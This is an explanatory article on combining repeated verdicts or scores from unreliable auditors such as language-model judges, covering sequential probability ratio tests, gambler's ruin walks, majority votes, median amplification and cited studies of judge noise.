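# Boosting a noisy auditor to pick a reliable AI output

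## Noisy auditors and what it means to boost one

Boosting a noisy auditor means putting the same question to an unreliable checker many times and combining the answers, so that the combined verdict is right more often than any single one. This is useful because generating several answers to a task with a language model takes far less work than telling which of them is good. Suppose a company has a model write eight patches for one software bug and wants to ship at most one of them. The patches are the *candidates*, and the company needs an *auditor* to check them first. An auditor is any procedure, such as a person, a test suite or a second language model, that looks at an output and returns a verdict or a score.

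Boosting an auditor is different from classical boosting in machine learning, which *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) traces to work by Schapire in 1990. Classical boosting uses supervised feedback to build a strong predictor out of weak ones. Boosting an auditor involves no training and only means calling the same auditor more times.

### Two error rates

An auditor that answers only "accept" or "reject" can make two kinds of error, which a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish. The *true-acceptance rate*, t, is the probability that one audit accepts a good output, averaged over good outputs. The *false-acceptance rate*, f, is the probability that one audit accepts a bad output, averaged over bad outputs. In medical testing, t is called sensitivity and 1 − f is called specificity, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses those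 names for language models that act as judges.

An auditor with t = 0.6 and f = 0.4 is only slightly better than a coin flip. If it audits 100 candidates once each, and half of them are good, it accepts on average 30 of the 50 good candidates and 20 of the 50 bad ones. So anyone who ships an accepted candidate has a 40% chance of shipping a bad one, compared with 50% without an audit.

By Bayes' theorem, one acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by t/f (Aksu, 2026, *Odds Law*). Here that factor is 1.5, so even odds become 3 to 2. The same auditor is much riskier to rely on when good candidates are scarce. If only one candidate in ten is good, odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 6, and six out of seven accepted candidates are bad.

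The auditor in the example is wrong equally often about good and bad outputs, but language models in this role tend to be lenient. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had fourteen models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. With t = 0.96 and f = 0.75, an acceptance multiplies the odds by only 1.28, less than with the feeble auditor in the example. A rejection from the same model is much stronger evidence, dividing the odds by about six. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found better results for a pool of eight model judges on competition mathematics, with t = 0.93 and f = 0.51, so that an acceptance multiplies the odds by 1.8.

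### The same rate, two kinds of error

Suppose now that the auditor examines two bad patches, A and B, ten times each. A tick marks an acceptance.

| Audit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A (bad) | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 4 of 10 |
| Patch B (bad) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 10 of 10 |

The two patches look the same after one audit, and only repeated audits can distinguish them. The *personal acceptance rate* of an output, θ, is the share of audits it would pass if the auditor examined it indefinitely. It is about 0.4 for patch A and close to 1 for patch B. Ten audits give only an estimate of θ. An output with θ = 0.4 would pass ten in a row about once in 10,000 attempts, so patch B's rate is clearly higher than that, but it could be 0.9, since an output with that rate would pass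 all ten about one time in three. The false-acceptance rate f is the average of θ over bad outputs, and t is its average over good ones.

The wrong verdicts on patch A are *call noise*, the part of the auditor's error that can change when the same output is audited again. Those on patch B are *fixed error*, the part that repeats in every audit. Both can affect the same output. For example, the verdicts on a bad patch with θ = 0.8 vary, but most are wrong no matter how many times it is audited.

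The mix of random and repeatable errors can't be determined from f alone. Two auditors can both have f = 0.4 but err differently. The first accepts each bad output with probability 0.4, independently on each call. The second always accepts the same 40% of bad outputs and always rejects the other 60%. Only the first gives new evidence when called again on the same output.

Most of the theory of boosting assumes the first kind of auditor, whose verdicts are *conditionally independent*. This means that, given whether the output is good or bad, knowing one verdict doesn't help predict the next. Iyengar models repeated calls as separate coin flips with probability θ. In that model, the condition holds exactly when all bad outputs share one value of θ and all good outputs share another.

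A small departure from conditional independence can defeat boosting. Suppose one bad output in ten always passes, like patch B, and the other nine have θ = 1/3, which keeps f at 0.4. A bad output that has passed once now passes again with probability 0.5 instead of 0.4, and a small pilot could easily miss the difference. Now suppose a candidate from a pool in which half are good has passed ten audits in a row. Under conditional independence, the odds that it is good have grown by a factor of 1.5^10, about 58, and the chance that it is bad is below 2%. With the one-in-ten flaw, that chance is 94%, because a good output with θ = 0.6 rarely passes ten times in a row.

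### How much of the error is noise

Call noise varies widely across repeated runs of real model judges. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models which of two responses was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for their question. On roughly a third of the questions a judge never changed its verdict, while on others its verdicts were close to random. Yagubyan had picked closely matched responses, so these rates are probably on the high side. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, set the sampling temperature to zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness, and ran four judges ten times on identical inputs. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%.

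A judge with a low flip rate can still be wrong. If it flips 0.13% of the time, it has almost no call noise left, so nearly all of its remaining mistakes must recur from run to run. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), the same Haiku model, on a different task and at a higher temperature, checked short answers against lists of required points. It marked 10.4% of the missing points as present and 0.1% of the present points as missing. The errors were clustered, with 25 of the 85 falling on five of the 130 checklist lines. Zhu could see this only because the correct verdicts were known in advance. Agreement between repeated runs measures only call noise. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for its own re-runs of 2,778 test questions, where between 2.6% and 6.6% of pass/fail verdicts flipped.

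*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that averaging sixteen evaluations of the same output, instead of using one, raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. A majority of fifteen independent votes, each right 74.7% of the time, would be right about 98% of the time. The comparison is loose because the experiment averaged scores and did not count votes, but the gap is far too wide for that difference to explain.

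"The same audit again" also needs a definition. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave a judge each item twice in one wording and twice in another, and found that rewording the prompt changed verdicts more than the judge's own noise did. An error that recurs under one wording can therefore disappear under another, so θ depends on both the output and the audit procedure. Picking the wording at random on each call turns some of the fixed error into call noise. Changing the judge as well may still leave much of the fixed error. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of Iyengar's eight judges, compared with about 15% if the judges had erred independently.

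### Auditing again and drawing again

A company unhappy with a 40% risk could boost the auditor by using it again on the patch that has just passed. It could instead have the model write a new patch and audit that one, but this would not boost the auditor.

A company could keep drawing new patches and ship the first one the auditor accepts. Each new patch has even odds of being good, and a single acceptance raises them to 3 to 2, as before. By Iyengar's formula, the chance of releasing a good output within N draws is (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N), where a is the probability that a draw is both good and accepted, and s is the probability that it is accepted at all. In the running example, a = 0.3 and s = 0.5, so the chance rises from 30% with one draw to 59.9% with ten, but it can never pass 60%. More draws make it more likely that the company ships a patch, but a shipped patch still has a 40% chance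 of being bad.

Auditing the same patch three times and taking the majority verdict amounts to using a better auditor. If the audits are conditionally independent, t rises from 0.6 to 0.648, f falls from 0.4 to 0.352, and the risk in an accepted patch falls to 35%. That is a small improvement for three calls, but more audits reduce the risk further, to about 2% with 101 audits.

The rule for combining the verdicts matters as much as their number. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, gives the example of a checker that accepts a bad output a quarter of the time. Taking the majority of three independent runs lowers this rate to 5/32, about 16%. Accepting whenever any run accepts raises it to 37/64, about 58%. People apply this second rule when they resubmit a rejected patch until it passes, as they routinely do with flaky tests.

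Lu classifies drawing new answers as a search policy, separate from amplifying the verifier. Search is still necessary because repeated audits cannot turn a bad candidate into a good one.

### Von Neumann and Christiano

Engineers first faced the problem in hardware. In 1951 the physicists Keith Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann were trying to design circuits from logical components that worked correctly only 51% of the time, according to a passage from *Turing's Cathedral* in the blog post *reliable organization of unreliable* (2012). Their project hired the mathematician John von Neumann as a consultant for one day, and the following January he gave five lectures on the subject.

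The central device in von Neumann's 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, is to feed the same data to three identical machines and pass on the majority answer. If each machine errs independently with probability η, the majority errs with probability 3η² − 2η³. For η = 0.4 that is 0.352, the same figure as for three audits of one patch. Von Neumann's vote-counter was itself an unreliable part, and he showed that the method improves reliability only if such a part fails less than one time in six. His full construction for arbitrary networks required a failure rate below 0.73%. Ordinary software counts votes practically without error, so these thresholds hardly matter for an auditor.

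He also made the important assumption that each malfunction is independent of every other. He called the alternative, in which malfunctions depend on each other and on the state of the network, "a good deal more realistic", but did not pursue it there.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied the idea to AI agents in October 2016 under the name *reliability amplification*. He wanted to build a strong agent out of many calls to a weaker one, and every extra call added a chance of failure. He therefore asked whether agents that are each harmful with small probability ε could be combined into an agent of similar ability that is harmful much less often. His proposal was to draw three agents, let them talk, have each propose an action, and hold an approval vote. The probability that two of the three are harmful is of order ε², small enough to ignore. The main risk is a single harmful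 agent, which has probability of about 3ε. Choosing among the proposals at random in that case would leave the overall risk at ε. The scheme works only if the two sound agents recognise a good proposal more often than chance, which here means they are auditors with t above f.

A reader suggested to Christiano that the mechanisms rely on independent results, since combining three identical agents is no use. Christiano agreed, and noted that he defined a "benign" agent as one that is benign on every input. His scheme can remove only the harm that comes from an unlucky draw of the agent. Another reader noticed that when almost every draw fails on a question, voting makes failure more likely. Christiano treated that as a separate problem, which he named security amplification. An unlucky draw corresponds to call noise, and a question on which almost every draw fails corresponds to fixed error,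 so Christiano had already distinguished the two in 2016.

### What a selector has to deliver

A *selector* is the whole procedure that runs the audits and then releases one candidate or none. It should seldom release a bad output and seldom reject all the good ones. Either goal is trivial alone. For example, a selector that never releases anything never releases a bad output. But a stricter selector is more likely to reject good candidates. If a batch holds a single good candidate and t = 0.6, one audit per candidate loses it 40% of the time, and a rule that demands two acceptances out of two loses it 64% of the time.

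The selector also needs to be able to abstain. If each of four candidates has an even chance of being good, one batch in sixteen contains no good output, and a selector that must release something will then release a bad one, however reliable its auditor has become. Iyengar counts an abstention as a failure, while Aksu separately measures reliability (the share of released outputs that are good) and coverage (how often the selector releases anything). Aksu's measures are better when a bad patch does more harm than no patch, because a single success rate treats the two outcomes as equally bad.

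Last, the number of calls needs a limit. Each audit uses resources, and Iyengar counts a call to a model judge as using as much as writing a whole new candidate. A procedure that continues until the evidence is clear, such as a gambler's ruin walk, has no fixed length, so it needs a cap and a rule for what to do on reaching it. Abstaining is usually the safe choice.

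## Testing one output: repeated verdicts as a gambler's ruin walk

A company that audits one patch many times can keep a count that starts at zero, rises by one with each acceptance and falls by one with each rejection. The company ships the patch if the count reaches +h and discards it if the count reaches −h. This procedure is a *gambler's ruin walk*, named after a gambler who bets one coin at a time until either he or his opponent has none left. Christiaan Huygens published a version of the problem in 1657, in which two players start with 12 points each and throw dice to take points from one another until one has none.

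The analysis requires conditional independence. Its simplest form also requires the auditor to be right with the same probability p about good and bad outputs. The auditor with t = 0.6 and f = 0.4 meets this condition, with p = 0.6.

### The chance of a wrong decision

Suppose the patch is good, and let u(k) be the probability that the walk ends at −h when the count stands at k. The next verdict raises the count with probability p and lowers it with probability 1 − p, so

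u(k) = p·u(k + 1) + (1 − p)·u(k − 1).

At the limits, u(h) = 0 and u(−h) = 1. Rearranging the equation gives

u(k) − u(k + 1) = ((1 − p)/p) · (u(k − 1) − u(k)).

Each step up therefore lowers the risk, but by less than the step before it. With p = 0.6, each reduction is two thirds of the previous one. The 2h reductions between −h and +h add up to 1, because the risk falls from 1 to 0 along the way. The h reductions above zero make up u(0), and they total ((1 − p)/p)^h times the h reductions below zero. Solving for u(0) gives

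error = 1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))^h).

By symmetry, a bad patch reaches +h with the same probability that a good patch reaches −h. For p = 0.6 and h = 12, the error is 1/(1 + 1.5^12), or about 0.76%. Raising h by one cuts the error by about a third.

### The number of calls

Each call moves the count toward the correct limit by 2p − 1 on average, which is 0.2 in the example. The walk ends at the correct limit with probability 1 − error and at the wrong one otherwise, so its final position is on average h(1 − 2·error) in the correct direction. Dividing the average distance by the average step gives

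expected calls = h(1 − 2·error)/(2p − 1).

Wald's identity justifies the division even though the number of steps depends on the verdicts. Whether the tenth call happens depends only on the first nine verdicts, so the tenth verdict still has its usual average. For h = 12, the formula gives 59 calls.

The two limits don't have to be equally far from zero. A company that worries more about accepting bad patches than rejecting good ones could accept at +12 and reject at −6. It would then accept 0.7% of bad patches and reject 8.7% of good ones, and testing a bad patch would take only 29 calls on average.

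A lower limit very close to zero discards many good outputs, though. Galanis, Göbel and colleagues (2016), in *Amplifiers for the Moran Process*, give the formula for a walk that starts one step above its lower limit, which they use to model a single mutant spreading through a population. If r = p/(1 − p) and the limits are n steps apart, the walk reaches the top with probability (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^n). If a company ships at +12 but discards a patch as soon as rejections lead by one, then n = 13, and with r = 1.5 it would ship only about a third of its good patches.

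### Fixing the number of votes in advance

An alternative is to fix the number of audits in advance and take the majority verdict. Matching the walk's 0.76% error this way requires 145 audits, about two and a half times the walk's average.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of N independent verdicts is wrong with probability at most e^(−2N(p − 1/2)²). Lu states the bound for a checker with acceptance rates of 2/3 and 1/3, where it becomes e^(−N/18). The bound is loose. It guarantees an error of at most 5% only with 54 or more votes, but an exercise in the MIT lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) shows that 23 are enough. With the same auditor, a walk with limits at ±5 takes 14 calls on average and has an error of 3%.

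Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, apply the same bound to a language model that judges answers to simple extraction tasks. They argue that calls made in fresh context windows are independent. In their experiments a small language model wrote the answers, but the judge was a program that took the correct label and flipped it with probability 0.25, independently each time. Wrong selections fell with the number of votes exactly as predicted. This confirms the arithmetic, but because the program's errors were independent by design, the experiment couldn't test whether a real judge's errors are independent.

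The walk needs fewer calls than a fixed vote because only the lead matters. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the patch is good by 1.5 and each rejection divides them by 1.5, so twelve acceptances and no rejections give the same evidence as 60 acceptances and 48 rejections. A fixed vote keeps calling the auditor when the lead is already overwhelming, and it accepts a patch on a vote of 73 to 72, which moves the odds only from even to 3 to 2. Stopping once one side has 73 votes helps a little, but it still takes about 122 calls.

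The walk's advantage over a fixed vote grows as the company demands more certainty. To keep the chance of error below one in a million, the walk takes about 175 calls and a fixed vote takes about 570. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when each signal is weak, the best fixed plan needs four times as many signals as the best sequential one. For the auditor with p = 0.6, the ratio of fixed to sequential calls approaches 3.97 as the permitted error goes to zero.

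Stopping early is safe only with a limit designed for it. If someone keeps auditing a bad patch with θ = 0.4 and ships it as soon as acceptances outnumber rejections, the probability that they eventually ship it is 2/3. The probability that acceptances ever lead by 12 is (2/3)^12, or 0.77%, however long the auditing continues. *ConSol* (2025), which uses a sequential test to decide when to stop sampling answers from a language model, criticises an earlier stopping rule for ignoring this effect of repeated looks at the data.

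### Wald's test

The walk is a special case of the sequential probability ratio test, which Wald introduced in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The tester starts with a likelihood ratio of 1 and, after each verdict, multiplies it by the probability of that verdict for a good output divided by its probability for a bad one. The tester accepts the output when the ratio reaches an upper threshold, rejects it when the ratio falls to a lower threshold, and otherwise asks again. For an auditor with p = 0.6, each "good" verdict multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and each "bad" verdict divides it by 1.5, so thresholds of 1.5^12 and 1/1.5^12 reproduce the walk with limits at ±12.

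*The sequential probability ratio test* bounds the errors by comparing probabilities. Every sequence of verdicts that ends in acceptance is at least B times as probable for a good output as for a bad one. Summed over all such sequences, the probability of accepting a good output is therefore at least B times that of accepting a bad one. Since no probability exceeds 1, the test accepts a bad output with probability at most 1/B. By the same reasoning, it rejects a good output with probability at most A. These are inequalities because the ratio can jump past a threshold, which is called overshoot. The plain walk always lands exactly on its limit, so its error has an exact formula.

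*Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved Wald's conjecture that no other test could do better on average. Any test whose two error rates are both no higher than those of a sequential probability ratio test needs at least as many observations on average, both when the output is good and when it is bad. The lecture notes call this result unexpectedly strong, since one might have expected some test to need fewer observations on bad outputs by using more on good ones.

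The theorem covers the average number of calls for two exact values of θ, here 0.6 and 0.4. It doesn't limit how long a single walk can run, and it gives no guarantee for an output with any other θ. For example, when h = 12, an output with θ = 0.5 takes h² = 144 calls on average, about as many as the fixed vote, and the walk accepts it half the time.

### An auditor that accepts most bad outputs

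The plain walk fails when the auditor accepts most bad outputs. Suppose t = 0.7 and f = 0.6. The auditor is still informative, because it accepts good outputs more often than bad ones, but the count drifts upward in both cases. With limits at ±12, the walk accepts 99.996% of good outputs and 99.2% of bad ones. Acceptance by this walk therefore multiplies the odds that an output is good by less than 1.01, which is worse than the factor of 7/6 from a single audit.

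A majority vote fails for the same reason, which is why Rautenberg and Schippkus require a false-acceptance rate below one half. According to Aksu, voting needs verdicts that are better than chance, while checking needs only a likelihood ratio t/f above 1. An auditor with t = 0.7 and f = 0.6 meets the requirement for checking, so boosting it should be possible.

Wald's test does so by giving the two verdicts different weights. An acceptance adds the logarithm of t/f to the running total, and a rejection adds the logarithm of (1 − t)/(1 − f):

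- acceptance: ln(0.7/0.6) = +0.154
- rejection: ln(0.3/0.4) = −0.288

One rejection now cancels nearly two acceptances. The total rises in the long run only if the auditor accepts the output more than 65.1% of the time. This break-even rate lies between f and t. Limits at ±4.87, the logarithm of 1.5^12, keep both error rates at or below about 0.8%. The walk takes about 220 calls on a good output and slightly fewer on a bad one. A fixed vote with its cut-off near 65% would need roughly 530 calls.

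Weighting the verdicts can make even a very lenient auditor useful. For the lenient models that Jain and colleagues tested, with t = 0.96 and f = 0.75, a rejection has a weight of −1.83. If the verdicts were conditionally independent, the weighted walk would need only about 30 calls for a good output and 20 for a bad one, compared with 59 for the even-handed auditor with p = 0.6. But that assumption is doubtful, because many of the wrong acceptances may well recur on every call.

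Evidence from different auditors can be added to the same total. Li and colleagues study this case for models that differ in accuracy, price and speed. The average evidence per call depends on whether the output is good or bad, so different auditors may be best in the two cases. For example, a lenient auditor with t = 0.9 and f = 0.45 supplies an average of 0.45 units per call when the output is good and 0.63 when it is bad. A strict auditor with t = 0.55 and f = 0.1 supplies 0.63 when the output is good and 0.45 when it is bad. Their rule calls the auditor that is better at confirming whichever answer currently looks more likely (here, the strict one while the output looks good). They prove that such a rule, using at most two models, approaches the lowest cost any rule can achieve as the permitted error shrinks. They also assume independent verdicts and known accuracies.

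### Calibrating the steps and the limits

The plain walk requires knowing only that t is above one half and f is below it, although setting h for a given error also requires an estimate of p. The weighted walk requires numerical values of t and f, and is sensitive to errors in them. Suppose the company believes f = 0.6 but the true value is 0.66, just above the break-even point of 0.651. The walk then drifts upward again for bad outputs and accepts about 70% of them.

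A mistake of that size is easy to make. The standard error of an estimate of f near 0.6 is about 5 percentage points with 100 labelled bad outputs and about 1.5 points with 1,000. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a paper on the statistical evaluation of language models with imperfect judges, estimates a judge's true and false positive rates from data with ground-truth labels and accounts for the randomness of those estimates in its error analysis. A company could do something similar by using a pessimistic value of f to choose its steps, though this would make the walks longer. Lu notes that a learned judge needs a separate justification for the assumed gap between its acceptance rates.

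The limits also depend on the share of good outputs among those under test. The walk's error of 0.76% is the chance of accepting a patch given that it is bad, which equals the chance that an accepted patch is bad only when half the patches are good. If only one patch in ten is good, the starting odds are 1 to 9, and a patch that reaches +12 is still bad 6.5% of the time.

Li and colleagues handle this by shifting both limits by the logarithm of the starting odds. For the auditor with p = 0.6, the shift is about 5.4 steps, so the company should wait for a lead of 18 acceptances before shipping a patch and can discard one when rejections lead by 7. If the starting odds are unknown, the company can still limit the fraction of bad patches that pass, but it can't promise much about the quality of those it ships.

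### Weak auditors and limited budgets

The number of calls grows quickly as the gap g = t − f shrinks. If the auditor is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, each verdict shifts the log odds by about 2g, and the count moves an average of g steps per call in the right direction. Each call therefore adds about 2g² of evidence on average, so the walk needs roughly ln(1/error)/(2g²) calls, and halving the gap quadruples that number.

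| t and f | Limit h | Error | Average calls, walk | Calls, fixed majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 6 | 0.62% | 15 | 37 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 12 | 0.76% | 59 | 145 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 24 | 0.80% | 236 | about 580 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 121 | 0.78% | 5,955 | about 14,600 |

By comparison, reducing the error takes few extra calls, because the number of calls grows only logarithmically as the error shrinks. Going from an error of 0.8% to one in a million roughly triples the length of the walk. So a company with a poor auditor usually gains more by improving the auditor, perhaps with a better prompt or a stronger model, than by making more calls. Boosting an auditor with rates of 0.51 and 0.49 is possible in theory, but it takes thousands of calls for one patch, which will rarely be worth it. Even a slight departure from independence could also outweigh such a small gap.

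Even with a decent auditor, some walks are long enough to hit a cap. The results below are for p = 0.6 and h = 12, with the company abstaining whenever that happens.

| Cap on calls | Patches left undecided | Average calls |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 37% | 46 |
| 100 | 12% | 55 |
| 145 | 3.2% | 58 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 59 |

The cap leaves some patches undecided but doesn't make the decisions less reliable. For walks of any length, a sequence of verdicts that ends at the correct limit is 129.7 times as probable as its mirror image, which ends at the wrong one. The error rate among decided patches is therefore 0.76% whatever the cap. It would rise if the company decided by the sign of the count at the cap instead of abstaining. For example, if half the patches in the pool are good, a patch with a count of +2 at the cap has a 31% chance of being bad.

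A cap that suits one auditor can be too low for a weaker one. With t = 0.55, f = 0.45 and limits at ±24, a cap of 100 verdicts leaves 88% of patches undecided. A company that runs a walk for each of many candidates can have the same problem, because its total budget has to cover all the walks.

### A debate that stops itself

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) uses Wald's test to decide when a debate between language models should end. In such a debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually for a fixed number of rounds. Morandi's system uses GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After each round, a separate call to Claude Opus 4.6 scores how far the answers agree, from 0 to 1.

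The judge returns a score instead of a verdict, so the step size varies. Morandi fits one probability distribution to the scores from debates that ended in a correct answer and another to those that ended in a wrong one, using 40 separate questions per benchmark. Each new score adds the log of the ratio of the two fitted densities to a running total. The debate stops when the total reaches ±2.94, which correspond to target error rates of 5%, or after eight rounds. If the debate reaches the eight-round limit, the system returns the most common answer and flags it as a best effort instead of abstaining.

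On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the debates stopped after 1.01 rounds on average. They used 4.06 model calls per question and were 97% accurate, while a fixed five-round debate used 15 calls and was 99% accurate. This is a 3.7-fold reduction in calls, but a plain vote among the three models, with no debate or judge, used only three calls and also scored 99%. Morandi acknowledges this and adds that none of the accuracy differences is statistically significant.

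These runs also barely test the accumulation of evidence, because 98% of the debates ended after a single score. In a debate about the number of children in a park, the judge gave a score of 1.00 and the total jumped to +266.7, about 90 times the distance to the limit. Forty calibration questions can't justify such extreme odds. At 99% accuracy, they would include less than one wrong answer on average, so the distribution for wrong answers was probably fitted to very few debates.

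On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the system ran to the eight-round cap on 99.5% of questions and used 32 calls on each. That was 2.1 times as many calls as the fixed debate used, for about the same accuracy. The models tended to agree whether or not they were right. In the calibration data, the judge's average score was 0.93 when the final answer was correct and 0.95 when it was wrong. The total barely moves because the score distributions for correct and wrong answers are nearly identical. Morandi thinks the most useful finding is that calibration can reveal before deployment that a judge's score carries no information about correctness, and that the stopping rule can't make up for this.

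Morandi also says that debate rounds violate independence, because the models have already read each other's answers. To measure the effect, Morandi simulated scores in which each round is correlated with the one before. The target for both error rates was 5%. With no correlation, the actual rates were 1.5% and 1.7%, below target because of overshoot. They rose to 4.4% and 4.8% at a correlation of 0.41, and to 6.5% and 7.2% at 0.6. Morandi concludes that the test remains a useful approximation for real debates, whose correlation plausibly lies between 0.2 and 0.5, but no longer gives a strict bound.

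That conclusion is reasonable for the kind of dependence simulated, although the error rates rose more than fourfold, and the margin left by overshoot absorbed much of the increase. In the simulated sequences, the correlation between two rounds fades as they get further apart, so a longer debate still adds new evidence. The simulation doesn't include a judge that misreads a particular answer the same way every round, which would produce a correlation that doesn't fade.

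## Taking the median of repeated scores

Many auditors return a number instead of a verdict. *Median amplification* combines such scores without the fitted probability distributions that Morandi's test needed. The company asks for many scores of the same patch and uses the median.

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100, and each score independently has at least a 3/4 chance of landing within 5 points (the tolerance) of the patch's true quality. A single score may fall outside the tolerance a quarter of the time, so it is too unreliable to use alone.

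### Why the median is rarely off

The computer-checked proof in *The Median Method* (Karayel, 2025) begins with the fact that scores within the tolerance sit next to each other in a sorted list, because any score between two of them is also within it. If this block contains more than half of the scores, it covers the middle position. So the median of m scores can be outside the tolerance only if at least half of them are.

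A score within the tolerance therefore counts like a correct verdict in a majority vote, and the Hoeffding bound for such a vote applies with p = 3/4:

P(median is off) ≤ e^(−2m(3/4 − 1/2)²) = e^(−m/8).

With 37 scores, the bound is 0.98%, but the exact binomial probability that 19 or more of them are off is 0.051%. Taking 19 scores instead of 37 is enough to keep the exact probability that most are off below 1%.

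Even the exact figure is pessimistic, because bad scores on opposite sides cancel. The median is too high only if more than half of the scores are too high. If each score has a one-in-eight chance of being too high and the same chance of being too low, the median of 37 scores is too high or too low about once in 40 million attempts.

An exercise in Chakrabarti (2024), *Data Stream Algorithms*, requires only that the probability of a score being too high and the probability of it being too low are each below one half. The median can therefore be within the tolerance even when most scores are not. If 40% of scores are too high and 40% too low, the median of 145 scores falls outside the tolerance only 1.5% of the time. But if the auditor overrates a particular patch on more than half of its calls, extra scores make the median more likely to be too high.

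The median trick comes from randomised algorithms. *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution* (Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani, 1986) appears to be the first paper to use it, for approximate counting problems such as estimating how many ways the nodes of a network can be paired up. Exact counting is usually too slow, so nobody can check which runs of the algorithm came close, but the median gives a reliable estimate without identifying them. Jerrum's later chapter *Sampling and counting* requires an approximate counter to succeed with probability 3/4, and remarks that any number strictly between 1/2 and 1 would do, since repetition can raise any of them to the same reliability.

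### Mean or median

Nine audits of a patch with a true quality of 70 return 68, 71, 69, 72, 70, 67, 73, 70 and 0. The last score is 0 because the judge misread the file. The median is 70 and the mean is 62.2, well outside the tolerance. More scores would dilute a single zero, but they wouldn't help if the judge misread the file on 10% of its calls. The mean would then settle at about 63, while the median would stay close to 70.

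The mean is better when there are no wild scores. With bell-shaped noise, the median needs about 57% more scores for the same precision. The median also discards information when the scale is coarse. Suppose one patch gets a 5 out of 5 on 40% of audits and another gets a 5 on 10%, and both get a 4 the rest of the time. With enough audits, both medians will almost always be 4, but the means will approach 4.4 and 4.1, which shows which patch is better.

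Both the mean and the median are in use. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) has a model judge score each of four responses eight times and picks the response with the highest mean. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal consultation, takes the median score from three different judge models. If two judges decide that a response meets a specific requirement and one decides that it doesn't, the median follows the majority, while the mean is a value that no judge chose. *DLawBench* compared the two rules on 168,383 sets of three scores. In the two categories that depend most on professional judgment, using the mean would have changed more than half of the scores by over 0.05. The choice of rule therefore matters, but this comparison can't establish which rule is more accurate.

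*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that the best way to combine judges depends on the task and the judges available. Using the whole distribution of a judge's possible scores usually worked better than using only the score it returned. The paper's method, which weights the judges differently for each example, beat the strongest single judge in 12 of 16 test settings.

### Averaging in groups first

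Sometimes the rare large values are real and should count. Suppose the auditor measures how long a patch takes to run, and the patch takes 1 second on 90% of runs and 11 seconds on the rest. Its average running time is 2 seconds, but the median of many runs is 1 second.

The *median of means* handles such cases. The company divides its measurements into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. With groups of ten, the most common result is one slow run per group, which gives an average of exactly 2 seconds, and the median of many group averages is also usually 2 seconds. Chakrabarti uses the same method for a memory-saving counter that is right on average but has a standard deviation of about 70% of the true count.

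Lugosi and Mendelson prove in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) that the method works whenever the scores have a finite standard deviation σ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of a group of b scores lies within 2σ/√b of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. This meets the condition for the median bound, so the median of k group averages falls outside that range with probability at most e^(−k/8). *Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations* (2026) gives a version for scores with infinite variance. The failure probability is the same, but the tolerance shrinks more slowly as the groups grow.

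The median of means has an advantage over a plain mean only when the company demands great certainty. With 370 scores in 37 groups of ten, the median of means is within 0.63σ of the true mean with 99% probability, while Chebyshev's inequality guarantees 0.52σ for the plain mean of the same scores. For a failure probability of one in a million, the median of means needs 1,110 scores in 111 groups to stay within the same 0.63σ. Chebyshev's inequality then guarantees only 30σ for the plain mean of 1,110 scores, and Lugosi and Mendelson note that this inequality is essentially the best available when only the variance is known. A judge that scores from 0 to 100 can't produce errors that extreme, so the method is more useful for running times or financial losses than for model judges.

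### Choosing the candidate with the highest score

A selector can score all N candidates in this way and choose the one with the highest median. This requires every median to be within the tolerance. If the company accepts a total failure probability of δ, it can allow each candidate a failure probability of δ/N. The chance that at least one median is outside the tolerance is then at most δ, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The lecture notes *Concentration Bounds, and Tricks* call this the union bound and stress that it holds even for dependent events, so only the repeated scores of the same candidate have to be independent of each other.

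Each candidate therefore needs 8 ln(N/δ) scores. For eight patches and δ = 1%, that is 54 scores per patch, or 432 in total, although 33 per patch are enough by the exact binomial calculation. For 800 patches, the formula gives 91 each. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* uses eight scores for each of four candidates, which is too few for a strong guarantee here. If each score had a 3/4 chance of being within the tolerance, the chance that at least one of the four medians was outside it could be as high as 38%.

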